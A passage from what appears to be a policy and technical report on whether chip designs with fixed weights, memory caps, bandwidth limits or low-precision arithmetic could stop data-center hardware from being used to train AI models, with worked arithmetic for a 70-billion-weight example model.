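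Some chips use compute-in-memory designs, in which the memory cells also do the multiplication, so the weights are harder to separate from the memory. A grid of resistive or phase-change cells holds a weight matrix. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows, each cell passes a current in proportion to its weight, and the currents add up along the columns. Training on the grid requires changing the cells.

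Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory*, found a way to change the weights rarely. Their system adds up the updates for each weight in digital memory. It sends a pulse to the weight's phase-change cell only when the total passes a threshold, about the smallest change that a pulse can reliably make, and then subtracts that amount from the total. They used it to train a network with 198,760 weights to recognize handwritten digits, with 30 passes through 60,000 images. The system updated the cells less than a thousandth as often as ordinary training, which would have changed every weight after every image. The network got 97.73% of the test images right, within 0.6 percentage points of a version trained in software.

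If the same saving held for the example model, 3.75 million steps would take fewer than 4,000 writes per cell, and even ordinary flash would last. That is a big extrapolation, because the digit network learned from one image at a time, so most of its updates were tiny and noisy, whereas a language model averages each update over millions of tokens. The method also needs a running total for every weight, which takes 280 GB for the example model at four bytes each. An operator with that much ordinary memory would use the grid only for its multipliers.

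A memory that allows a few thousand writes is appealing as a compromise because a user could load a new model every week for twenty years with about 1,000 writes, far fewer than ordinary training needs. But *Spiking Neural Networks for Inference and Learning* (2019) describes a way around any such limit, by training the network on other hardware and then copying the finished weights over. The limit only affects training on the chip itself, and only if the multipliers can't get weights from anywhere else. Attention makes it hard to restrict the multipliers this way, because its queries and keys change with every request. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) lists attention alongside training as work that requires too many updates for resistive cells. A designer therefore has to add multipliers that take both inputs from ordinary memory, and an operator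 can use these for training.

### Chips with a model built in

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, announced a chip with permanent weights in February 2026. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the HC1 stores the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM. SRAM beside it holds the KV cache and any adapters. The company says a single transistor stores four bits of weight and does the related multiplication, but keeps the details secret. A different model requires new masks for two metal layers, and customers can have working cards about two months after they supply the weights.

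In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, reports that by the company's own measurement the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as its best competitor. He also says that storing most of the weights in three or six bits made the model somewhat worse.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, explain their method more fully, but have only designed and simulated their chips. Their design stores OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion weights, in the wiring of 16 chips. The weights have four bits each, so there are only 16 possible values. For each output of a layer, the chip has a separate region for each value, and a wire carries each input to the region that matches its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum by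 its value once:

ax₁ + ax₂ + … + axₙ = a(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The chip then adds the results from all the regions. The weights exist only as the routes of the wires in metal layers 8 to 11, and the other layers are the same on all 16 chips. Sharing those other layers saves money because masks for the finest layers cost the most.

Liu and colleagues' design still needs a lot of writable memory. Each chip has a 320 MB buffer for the KV cache, plus HBM for the overflow and for the embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. The chip also has a programmable unit for attention, normalization and similar operations. This unit takes up 3.4% of the chip's area, while the hardwired weights take up 69%.

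Hardwiring also makes the backward pass harder. To compute dX, the gradient passed back through a layer, a chip has to multiply by Wᵀ, which an ordinary chip can load in place of W. A compute-in-memory grid can do this multiplication by running in reverse. Nandakumar and colleagues apply the error to the columns and read the result from the rows. In the hardwired design, the wires carry inputs to sums for each output, and no circuit multiplies by Wᵀ. The operator would have to compute dX in the small programmable unit or on other hardware, or use a training method that needs only forward passes.

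Several research designs for phones and other small devices also combine ROM with writable memory. *ROMA* (2025) keeps the main model in ROM, with adapters and the KV cache in SRAM. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses adapters so that one chip can do different tasks. *TOM* (2026) describes adapters as ideal for ROM because they leave the original weights untouched. The HC1 supports adapters, and Liu and colleagues list them as future work. Chips with fixed weights will probably include some memory for trained additions, since customers want it.

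### What can be trained around fixed weights

The most common addition is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The example model multiplies activations by a fixed matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + A·B

A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. The number r, called the rank, is usually far smaller than m or n. The adapter has r(m + n) trainable numbers in place of the mn in W. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the method is based on the idea that the changes needed to adapt a model have a simple structure that thin matrices can capture. The chip can multiply the activations by W in the fixed circuits and by A and then B in ordinary circuits, and add the two results, without computing W + A·B.

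In the example model, m + n totals 51,200 across the four attention matrices in each layer and 110,592 across the three feedforward matrices. Over 80 layers, the adapters have about 12.9 million trainable numbers per unit of rank.

A trained prefix adapts the model to a task without adding weights. Before a conversation begins, the operator loads the KV cache with keys and values for some imaginary tokens, chosen by gradient descent to make the model do the task well. Each imaginary token has about 164,000 numbers in the example model. Later tokens attend to the prefix as they would to a written instruction, but its keys and values don't have to be ones that real words would produce. The effect is limited because each attention head's output becomes a weighted average of its normal output and a mixture of the prefix's values.

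The operator can also add small networks between the layers. A typical one reduces the 8,192 activations to perhaps 64 numbers, applies a simple function and expands the result back to 8,192.

| Addition to the example model | Trainable numbers | Share of the model's weights | Memory at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix of 100 positions | 16 million | 0.02% | 33 MB |
| Prefix of 1,000 positions | 164 million | 0.2% | 330 MB |
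| Small networks of width 64, two per layer | 168 million | 0.2% | 340 MB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 207 million | 0.3% | 410 MB |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 1.7 billion | 2.3% | 3.3 GB |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 3.3 billion | 4.7% | 6.6 GB |

A designer can't exclude these additions just by limiting writable memory, because even the largest adapter in the table takes only as much space as the KV caches of two or three long conversations. Blocking prefixes would require a chip that fills the KV cache only from its own forward pass and never lets software write to it. Operators then couldn't use one group of chips for prefill and another for decoding, the arrangement *FlashAccel* assumes. Blocking adapters and added networks would require the same joined-up layers that would rule out the backward pass.

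Even then, an operator could use other hardware to train a separate network that adjusts the fixed model's output. Because this network only reads from the fixed model, its gradients don't have to pass back through the fixed weights. Gradients for additions inside the model do, but training these additions doesn't require dW for the main weights, so it takes about 4 operations per weight per token instead of 6. At that rate, an operator could train an adapter for the example model on 35 billion tokens before reaching the 10²² operations at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start to monitor training.

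### How much adapters can add

Adapters do nearly as well as full fine-tuning on narrow tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes the comparisons. With adapters of rank 1 to 8, GPT-3 matched or beat a fully fine-tuned version. Across more than 100 tasks on a smaller model, LoRA scored about 2 points lower than full fine-tuning on average. Some early reports of equal performance used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it. With separate data for each step and 10 to 20 runs of each experiment, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

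The gap is larger when a model has to learn a lot of new material. *Task Format* cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, both in training on examples of instructions and answers and in continued pre-training on raw text. Rank 256 closed the gap for instructions but not for continued pre-training. *SRPO* (2026) cites another study in which LoRA fell 13% behind after a lot of training on example answers.

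The result is different for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and learns from a score for each attempt. *SRPO* reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on competition mathematics problems. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews work in which even the lowest-rank adapters did about as well as changing all the weights. One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning needs little capacity, which makes sense because a score contains much less information than a page of text.

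*What Broke & Why* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, LoRA moved the weights only about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. LoRA also did not change the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. This is sometimes an advantage, since full fine-tuning disturbed those layers and damaged an existing ability.

An adapter is therefore poorly suited to teaching a model a large body of new knowledge, but it works well for changing how the model uses what it already has. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance on hard problems, so even a small adapter may add a lot of capability. A supplier of chips with a fixed model should assume that users can get most of the benefit of fine-tuning that model on a narrow task. But the supplier chooses the model, and these comparisons give no reason to expect an adapter to make an 8-billion-weight model as capable as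 a leading one.

### What fixed weights prevent, and what they cost

Fixed weights stop an operator from using the hardwired circuits to build another model. The operator can't start again from random weights, add layers, make the layers wider or replace the main weights with better ones trained elsewhere. They also can't merge a finished adapter into the main weights before training another, so they would have to keep every adapter, and each one would take more memory. In principle, an adapter with a high enough rank could cancel W and replace it with any other matrix, but it would need more writable numbers than the model has weights.

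This is a durable barrier. Specialists can use a focused ion beam to cut and reconnect individual wires on a finished chip, but they can't do this for billions of weights. The practical way around the barrier is to make new chips. That is a modest obstacle for a country with its own advanced chip factory, because Taalas needs only two new mask layers and two months. But the country would first have to train the new model on other hardware.

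The barrier also depends on how much general-purpose hardware surrounds the fixed weights. An operator could ignore the built-in model and train an unrelated network in the writable memory, using the circuits that handle attention. In the design by Liu and colleagues, those circuits are a small part of the chip, so training would probably be very slow, though they haven't measured it. Adding large programmable units next to the ROM would weaken the barrier even if the weights stayed fixed, so someone verifying a treaty would have to check what else is on the chip. Fixing a model's weights also doesn't prevent it from generating text to train other models.

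For honest users, the main drawback is that the model gets old. The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes as quite old by the standards of AI. Meta released the model in mid-2024, more than a year and a half before Taalas announced the chip. If such a chip stayed in use for six years, the working life that Google's engineers assume for their own chips, its owner would end up running a model at least six years old. Adapters could correct some of the model's faults, but not if the supplier had removed them to prevent fine-tuning.

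Liu and colleagues estimate that the first version of their system would cost $184 million, and that replacing the chips each time the weights change would cost $44.3 million, provided the new model has the same shape. With two updates over three years, they put the total at $275 million, compared with $530 million for 10,000 H100s. But they assume that each H100 produces 45 tokens a second, and operators who serve many users in one batch can get far more, so the savings are probably much smaller. The speed and low power of hardwired chips could still attract buyers without a treaty.

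Those buyers will probably own other chips as well. AMD, which makes GPUs for both training and inference, bought Taalas in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). AMD plans to use hardwired chips alongside its Instinct GPUs, as *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reported. A company could then run a stable, popular model cheaply on the hardwired chips and use the GPUs for newer models. A data center with both kinds of chip could still train on the GPUs.

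## Memory for activations, gradients and optimizer state

Software can rewrite the weights on an ordinary GPU or TPU, but training also takes much more memory than inference, because it has to store gradients, optimizer state and activations. A treaty designer might therefore hope to give each rack of chips enough memory to serve a model but too little to train it.

### Sixteen bytes per weight

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance). It moves each weight in proportion to the momentum divided by the square root of the variance, so a weight whose gradients keep changing sign moves less than one whose gradients keep the same sign.

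In mixed-precision training, the chips run the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers. The optimizer works in 32 bits and keeps its own 32-bit copy of the weights, because small updates would vanish in 16-bit rounding. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up the memory this takes:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Example model (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
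| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Inference needs only the memory listed in the first row, so training takes eight times as much before counting activations. The ratio rises to sixteen if the operator rounds the finished weights to one byte each. The example model's 16-bit weights fit on two H100s, while its training state fills fourteen.

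Rajbhandari and colleagues point out that GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, takes only 3 GB to store, yet standard software couldn't train it on a 32 GB chip. The training state takes 24 GB, and a temporary buffer for combining gradients can take another 6 GB. Free memory also gets split into pieces too small to use, and in extreme cases training runs failed with more than 30% of the memory still free.

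### Activations

The memory for activations depends on how much text the chips process at once. For one layer of a transformer, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate it in bytes as:

s·b·h·(34 + 5·a·s/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in each sequence, b is the number of sequences the chips process together, h is the hidden width, and a is the number of attention heads. The 34 is the number of bytes the backward pass needs from each token per unit of width: 11 for attention, 19 for the feedforward part and 4 for normalization.

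The second term comes from the attention scores, which form an s × s table for each head. The chips store 5 bytes for each entry: 2 for the softmax output and 3 for dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training.

For the example model and one sequence of 8,192 tokens, s and h are both 8,192 and a is 64. The term 5·a·s/h is 320, so the activations take 67 million × 354 bytes, or 23.8 GB per layer. The activations for all 80 layers take 1.9 TB, more than the weights, gradients and optimizer state together.

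Chips can avoid storing most activations by recomputing them. In full recomputation, a chip keeps only the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip runs that layer forward again, uses the activations and discards them. This adds one forward pass, or a third more arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 30 to 40% increase in execution time.

They also tested recomputing only the attention scores and related results, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. The figures below give the memory for the example model and the slowdowns they measured on other models, with sequences of 2,048 tokens.

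| What the chips keep | Memory per layer | Memory for 80 layers | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 23.8 GB | 1,900 GB | none |
| All except attention scores | 2.3 GB | 183 GB | 2 to 7% |
| Only each layer's input | 0.13 GB | 10.7 GB | 30 to 40% |

Selective recomputation adds proportionally more arithmetic as sequences get longer, because attention makes up a larger share of the work. Korthikanti and colleagues approximate the extra arithmetic as s/(6h) of the total, where s is the sequence length and h is the hidden size. For the example model at 8,192 tokens, that is at most about 17%.

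The formula describes an older kind of layer, with dropout, a feedforward part four times the hidden width, and separate keys and values for every head. Llama 3 doesn't use dropout, shares its keys and values among heads, and has three feedforward matrices instead of two. Counting its activations the same way gives about 33.5 instead of 34, so the lower two rows hardly change. The scores would take 2 bytes per entry instead of 5, which would reduce the top row to about 870 GB.

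A training batch of 4 million tokens contains about 500 such sequences, but the chips don't have to hold them all at once. A group of chips can process one sequence, add its gradients to a running total, and reuse the memory for the next.

The example model's KV cache takes 0.33 MB per token, while its training activations take 22 MB per token excluding attention scores, or 1.3 MB with full recomputation. But the cache for a single conversation of 131,072 tokens takes 43 GB. The caches for 23 such conversations, together with the 16-bit weights, take up as much memory as the model's entire training state.

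### Smaller optimizer state

An operator with too little memory can start by compressing the two running averages, which take up half of the 16 bytes per weight. Storing them in 8 bits each, with a shared scale for each small block of numbers, cuts the total to about 10 bytes per weight. The example model then needs 700 GB.

A factored optimizer doesn't store a variance for every weight. For each weight matrix, it keeps one total for each row and one for each column, and estimates the individual entries:

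vᵢⱼ ≈ rᵢcⱼ / Σr

Here rᵢ is the total for row i, cⱼ is the total for column j, and Σr is the sum of all the row totals. One of the example model's feedforward matrices has 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns. The optimizer replaces its 235 million variances with 36,864 totals, which eliminates almost all of the 4 bytes per variance.

Low-rank methods compress the gradient before averaging it. If the gradient G has m rows and n columns, the optimizer multiplies it by a thin matrix Pᵀ to reduce it to r rows, keeps both averages at that smaller size, and multiplies the resulting update by P to restore the full size. With r = 1,024, the averages for the same feedforward matrix take about 1.1 bytes per weight instead of 8, including the space for P. Unlike LoRA, the method updates the main weights. By choosing a new P from time to time, it can change them in many more than r directions over a run.

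These savings don't require new hardware, but they may affect learning. Rajbhandari and colleagues warn that coarser statistics could weaken the mathematical guarantees that training will converge. If a compact optimizer needs 10% more steps to produce an equally good model, its chip-hour multiplier is about 1.1.

### Dividing the state among chips

The simplest way to train on many chips is to give each one a complete copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. With 64 chips, 63 of the copies are redundant. ZeRO, a system by Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes this duplication in three stages. It first divides the optimizer state among the chips, so each chip updates only its own share of the weights. It then divides the gradients, and finally the weights. In the last stage, the chips collect each layer's weights from one another just before using them and discard them afterwards.

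| What 64 chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip, example model | Data sent between chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,120 GB | baseline |
| Optimizer state | 293 GB | baseline |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 155 GB | baseline |
| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 17.5 GB | 50% more |

With all three stages and full recomputation, each of 64 H100s could train on its own 8,192-token sequence using roughly 40 GB, half the chip's memory. This includes working space for one layer and the final output.

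Rajbhandari and colleagues built the first two stages and also split each layer across the chips in a server. On 400 of NVIDIA's V100 chips, they trained models with 100 billion weights more than ten times as fast as the best existing system. Between 64 and 400 chips, each doubling of the number of chips more than doubled the speed, because each chip held less state and could process larger batches.

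Chips can share activations too. Korthikanti and colleagues divided all of a layer's activations among 8 chips, which cuts the activation memory on each chip to an eighth. Giving different layers to different groups of chips doesn't help as much. To keep every chip busy, the first group has to start new sequences before the gradients for earlier ones come back. With twice as many groups, each has half as many layers, but the first must hold activations for twice as many sequences, so its activation memory doesn't shrink.

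A limit on memory per chip is therefore a weak barrier when the chips have fast links. On a pod of 8,960 TPUs, ZeRO would leave each chip with only 0.125 GB of the example model's training state. Activations take more memory, but recomputation can reduce that while multiplying the compute needed by no more than about 1.4, which is about three months of growth at the pace Ansari reports.

### Moving the state to ordinary memory

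Servers also have host memory, the cheaper memory attached to their general-purpose processors. It is well suited to holding the optimizer state, which the optimizer uses only once per step and does little arithmetic on. The AI chips send their gradients to the host, which updates the weights and sends them back.

The reported slowdown varies with how much data has to move. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite an earlier system that spent up to 50% of its training time on transfers between GPUs and host memory. A large batch makes these transfers less frequent. If the example model is trained on 64 H100s in eight servers at 40% of peak speed, one step of 4 million tokens takes about 66 seconds. Each chip sends 2.2 GB of gradients and receives 2.2 GB of weights, which takes about 0.1 seconds at 50 GB/s. Reading and rewriting the 840 GB of optimizer state in host memory adds about a second if each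 server's memory runs at 200 GB/s. Together, these delays add less than 2% to the step time.

Newer hardware makes offloading even easier. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, each AI chip shares a 900 GB/s link with its host processor. A treaty that limits HBM would therefore have to limit host memory too, and perhaps solid-state drives, though these are slower.

### Would a memory cap prevent training?

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a version of this cap. It suggests dividing a data center into groups of chips, each with only enough memory and fast storage to serve the largest permitted model at reasonable efficiency. The paper's example is a GB200 rack with 72 chips and 13.5 TB of HBM. The detailed estimates come from an appendix that the company generated with Claude, but the memory arithmetic is easy to check.

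With one-byte weights, the rack can hold a model of about 13 trillion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, it can hold the training state for only about 0.8 trillion. An aggressive recipe with 8-bit arithmetic, described in the appendix, needs 8 bytes per weight, which raises the limit to 1.7 trillion. So before counting activations, the rack can hold a model 8 to 16 times as large for inference as for training.

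A working server can't fill its memory with weights, though. Lucid Computing's example rack serves a model of 6 trillion weights and uses the remaining memory, about 7 TB, mainly for KV caches. The model it serves is therefore only 3.5 to 7 times as large as the largest model it could train. Including host memory, the rack has 30.5 TB, enough to hold the training state for 1.9 to 3.8 trillion weights.

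Serving long conversations can take at least as much memory as training. To serve the example model with one-byte weights and 16 conversations of 131,072 tokens, a group of chips needs 757 GB. Training the same model at 8 bytes per weight takes 560 GB, which would leave almost 200 GB on those chips for activations. Capping memory at 560 GB would make training harder, but it would also limit the server to 11 such conversations. The operator could work around the cap by compressing the caches to serve more conversations, or by offloading to train with less memory.

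Mixture-of-experts models also need a lot of memory for inference, because the chips must hold all the experts. A rack that can serve a large one therefore has enough memory to train a substantial dense model. Lucid Computing assumes a model of 6 trillion weights that uses 400 billion for each token. The same HBM could hold the training state for a dense model of 0.8 to 1.7 trillion weights. The dense model would use all its weights for every token, so it would need two to four times as much arithmetic per token as the mixture-of-experts model, though it wouldn't necessarily be better.

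A cap therefore limits the size of the model a group can train but doesn't prevent training. Pre-training the example model would already break the draft treaty's limit, yet its training state fills only about a twelfth of the rack's HBM. Training a model of 0.8 trillion weights would exceed the limit after about 200 billion tokens. Lucid Computing says its design aims only to deter pre-training of models larger than its racks can serve. It leaves smaller models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a rack to other safeguards.

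The cap matters more for very large models. A model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the one in Lucid Computing's example, would need 480 to 960 TB of training state, enough to fill the HBM of 36 to 71 racks. If the racks had fast links, the operator could divide the state among them as ZeRO does, so the design also restricts traffic between racks.

A limit on HBM would be fairly hard to undo because manufacturers bond HBM into the same package as the processor, but host memory and drives are easier to add. Lucid Computing recommends that operators declare all storage in each group and that inspectors check it, because undeclared drives could hold more of the training state.

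### Chips with only SRAM

A stricter design would leave out HBM and use only the SRAM on the processor. With 384 MB of SRAM per chip, the amount on Google's TPU 8i, it would take 365 chips to store the example model's 16-bit weights and about 2,900 to store its training state.

Training would also need memory for activations. With the 80 layers on 80 groups of chips, the groups would need to work on up to 80 sequences at once to stay busy. Even with full recomputation, the chips would still have to store about 435 GB of layer inputs for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Storing them would take about 1,100 more chips, for a total of about 4,000.

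This would prevent an operator with a few hundred chips from training the example model in the usual way, even though they could run it. But the largest training runs, such as Meta's, already use more than 4,000 chips, and an operator with that many SRAM-only chips would have enough memory for the example model. They would still need links fast enough to move activations between groups of chips. Inference also needs good links on such a system, because even one copy of the weights occupies hundreds of chips.

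The design would greatly limit what honest users could do. The KV cache for one conversation of 131,072 tokens would fill the SRAM of 112 chips, so the design suits short conversations with small models much better than long ones. If the connection were fast enough, adding host memory would help both users with long conversations and operators who want to train.

### The export rule's limit on memory speed

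US export policy instead regulates memory by its speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has officials consider certain exports to China and Macau case by case rather than refusing them by default. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Total DRAM bandwidth is how fast the chip exchanges data with DRAM, including HBM.

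NVIDIA's H200 qualifies, with a processing score of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. AMD's MI325X comes close to both limits, with a score of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

The bandwidth limit affects decoding more than training. With two-byte weights, the H200 must handle about 206 simultaneous requests before arithmetic limits its decoding speed. With fewer requests, halving the bandwidth would roughly halve its output. In training, a single sequence of 8,192 tokens provides about 40 times as much arithmetic per reading of the weights as those 206 requests, so the H200 would need only about 120 GB/s to keep its arithmetic units supplied with weights.

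Training does use memory bandwidth in other ways. Normalization, for example, does little arithmetic on each number it reads. Korthikanti and colleagues sped up the forward pass by 6% by dividing normalization and dropout among 8 chips instead of repeating them on each one. Slower memory would make such operations take longer, but they take up a small part of the total time.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats both thresholds as proxies for training capability. It argues that more DRAM bandwidth lets developers train larger models, use chips more efficiently and adopt designs such as mixture-of-experts. This is partly right, but the size of the model that chips can train depends mainly on how much memory they have, which the rule does not limit. Mixture-of-experts models do less computation for each weight they read from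 memory, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. If a model used 400 billion of its 6 trillion weights per token, 8,192 tokens would give each expert about 550 on average. That is still more than the 206 needed to keep an H200 busy, and the operator could raise the number by processing more sequences at once. Reinforcement learning benefits more from bandwidth, because the model has to generate its own attempts token by token.

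The rule isn't designed to keep the exported chips from training. It even requires exporters to verify that cloud providers won't pass on weights trained on the chips without authorization, except to users named in the license application. A regulator who wanted to limit memory capacity could build on the existing procedure, in which an independent US laboratory must confirm the capacity of the DRAM packaged with each type of chip.

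A limit on DRAM bandwidth also misses chips that use only SRAM. The rule covers data moving between a processor and separate DRAM chips, so by its wording it excludes SRAM on the processor. A chip with no DRAM would meet the bandwidth limit however quickly it generated tokens, and only the limit on processing performance would apply.

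## Number formats and the width of accumulators

The export rule's processing score depends partly on how many bits a chip uses for each number. A designer could also limit the number of bits directly. A finished model usually still works after its operator rounds the weights to 8 or even 4 bits, but training has to record changes far smaller than the weights. A chip that could only handle low-precision numbers might therefore run models well but train them badly.

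### How rounding erases an update

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its digits. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, which gives it 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight near 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, so the gap between neighboring values is:

2⁻⁶ / 128 = 2⁻¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

If the optimizer adds 3 × 10⁻⁵ to this weight, the result is a quarter of the way to the next BF16 value, so the chip rounds it back to the original value. A thousand such updates would also have no effect, although together they should have added 0.03 and more than doubled the weight.

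The usual solution is the 32-bit copy of the weights, often called the master weights, which takes up 4 of the 16 bytes per weight in ordinary training. FP32 has 23 fraction bits, so its values near 0.02 are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart. The optimizer adds every update to the master copy, and the chip rounds it to BF16 for the next forward and backward pass. In the example, the BF16 weight stays the same after the first two updates. After the third, the master weight has moved 9 × 10⁻⁵, more than half the gap between BF16 values, so it rounds up to the next one.

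Stochastic rounding works without a master copy. Instead of always choosing the nearest value, the chip chooses at random between the value below (a₁) and the value above (a₂). *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) gives the probability of rounding a number a upward as:

(a − a₁) / (a₂ − a₁)

For the example weight, this is about 0.25. About three updates in four leave the weight unchanged and the rest move it too far, but the average change is right. The circuit is simple because it needs no extra multiplication or division.

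Early results with stochastic rounding were disappointing. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) cites a language model with 420 million weights whose loss was 2% worse than with master weights. But its own experiments, on models of up to 7 billion weights, found that BF16 with stochastic rounding could do better than the usual mixture of BF16 and FP32. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that BF16 weights with stochastic rounding performed nearly as well as FP32 weights, even with the smallest batches.

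Rounding also matters in reinforcement learning, where updates are often tiny. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), training in BF16 had changed only 1.16% of the weights after four optimizer steps, compared with 9.21% in FP16, which has three more fraction bits. BF16 training was slower at first but usually caught up later, and stochastic rounding closed the gap in speed.

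*ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) removes the master weights even with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. A common version of FP8 has 3 fraction bits, so its values near 0.02 are about 0.002 apart. After each step, the optimizer rounds the weights and adds the rounding error to the momentum, so that later updates compensate for it. This takes no extra memory because the momentum is already stored. On models of up to 2.1 billion weights, the loss was nearly the same as with master weights.

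A designer therefore can't prevent training just by leaving out 32-bit multipliers. A slow circuit or the host processor can update the master weights.

### Small products in long sums

Multiplying matrices also requires long sums. The chip adds up the products in a register called an accumulator, which has a limited number of bits. As the total grows, the gap between the values the register can hold grows too, and small products start to get rounded away.

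When the total in an accumulator with 14 bits of precision reaches 1, the next larger value it can hold is 1.00012. If the remaining 4,000 products are 0.00005 each, each addition leaves the total at 1, so the chip returns 1 instead of 1.2. Errors in real sums are rarely this large, because the products vary in size and sign.

DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained its V3 model in FP8 on NVIDIA's H800, a close relative of the H100. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the chip kept only about 14 bits when it added FP8 products. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the circuit aligns 32 products by their exponents, cuts off everything after the 13th fraction bit, and adds the truncated products to a 22-bit register. In a test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

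DeepSeek fixed this in software. After every 128 products, the program moves the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose units, which add it to a 32-bit total. The matrix units then start again from zero, so their total stays small and fewer products get lost. One group of threads can move its sums while another uses the matrix units, which keeps the slowdown small.

DeepSeek tested its FP8 training method on two smaller models, each trained on about 1 trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. It then used the method to train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. It kept BF16 or FP32 for attention, normalization, the embedding and output layers, and the part that assigns tokens to experts, and FP32 for the master weights and gradients.

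### Why gradients need more care than outputs

A rounding error in inference affects one answer, and often doesn't change which token the model chooses. In training, the error goes into the weights and stays there. Random errors partly cancel over many steps, but errors that are mostly in one direction add up.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports NVIDIA experiments in which stochastic rounding was essential for the gradients because it removed their bias. It does harm in the forward pass, because individual errors are larger than with ordinary rounding.

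Sums for gradients can also be much longer than those in the forward pass. In the example model, most forward-pass sums have 8,192 products, and the longest have 28,672. The gradient of a weight is a sum over tokens, so a batch of 4 million tokens contributes 4 million products, split across many chips and many smaller matrix multiplications.

Many gradients are also too small for FP16. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the error by a constant, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. This makes every gradient 1,024 times as large, so the gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. The optimizer converts the gradients to FP32 and divides them by 1,024 before using them. If the constant is so large that some gradients exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504, the software skips the step and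 tries a smaller constant. Loss scaling also fixed the vanishing gradients on Apple's engine.

BF16 rarely needs loss scaling because it covers the same range as FP32. FP8's range is so narrow that one scaling factor for a whole matrix often isn't enough, since a single very large number would force the software to shrink all the others. DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for every 128 activations and for every 128 × 128 block of weights.

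### Training in 4 bits

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. NVIDIA's NVFP4 makes FP4 usable by giving every 16 numbers a shared scale in FP8, and every matrix another scale in FP32. A rival format, MXFP4, has one scale for every 32 numbers, and that scale must be a power of two.

NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two models did about equally well on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did somewhat worse at coding, with 56.67% against 59.52%, though NVIDIA suspects this was partly noise.

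The run depended on several techniques besides stochastic rounding. Before computing dW, the software mixed each group of 16 numbers by adding and subtracting them in different combinations, which spread any very large number over the whole group. It mixed both matrices the same way, so the mixing canceled out in the product. The software also grouped weights in square blocks so that they had the same rounded values in the forward and backward passes.

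When NVIDIA put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged (the loss rose instead of falling). The final run kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly near the end of the network. It also kept attention, normalization and the embedding and output layers in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights, weight gradients and optimizer state in FP32.

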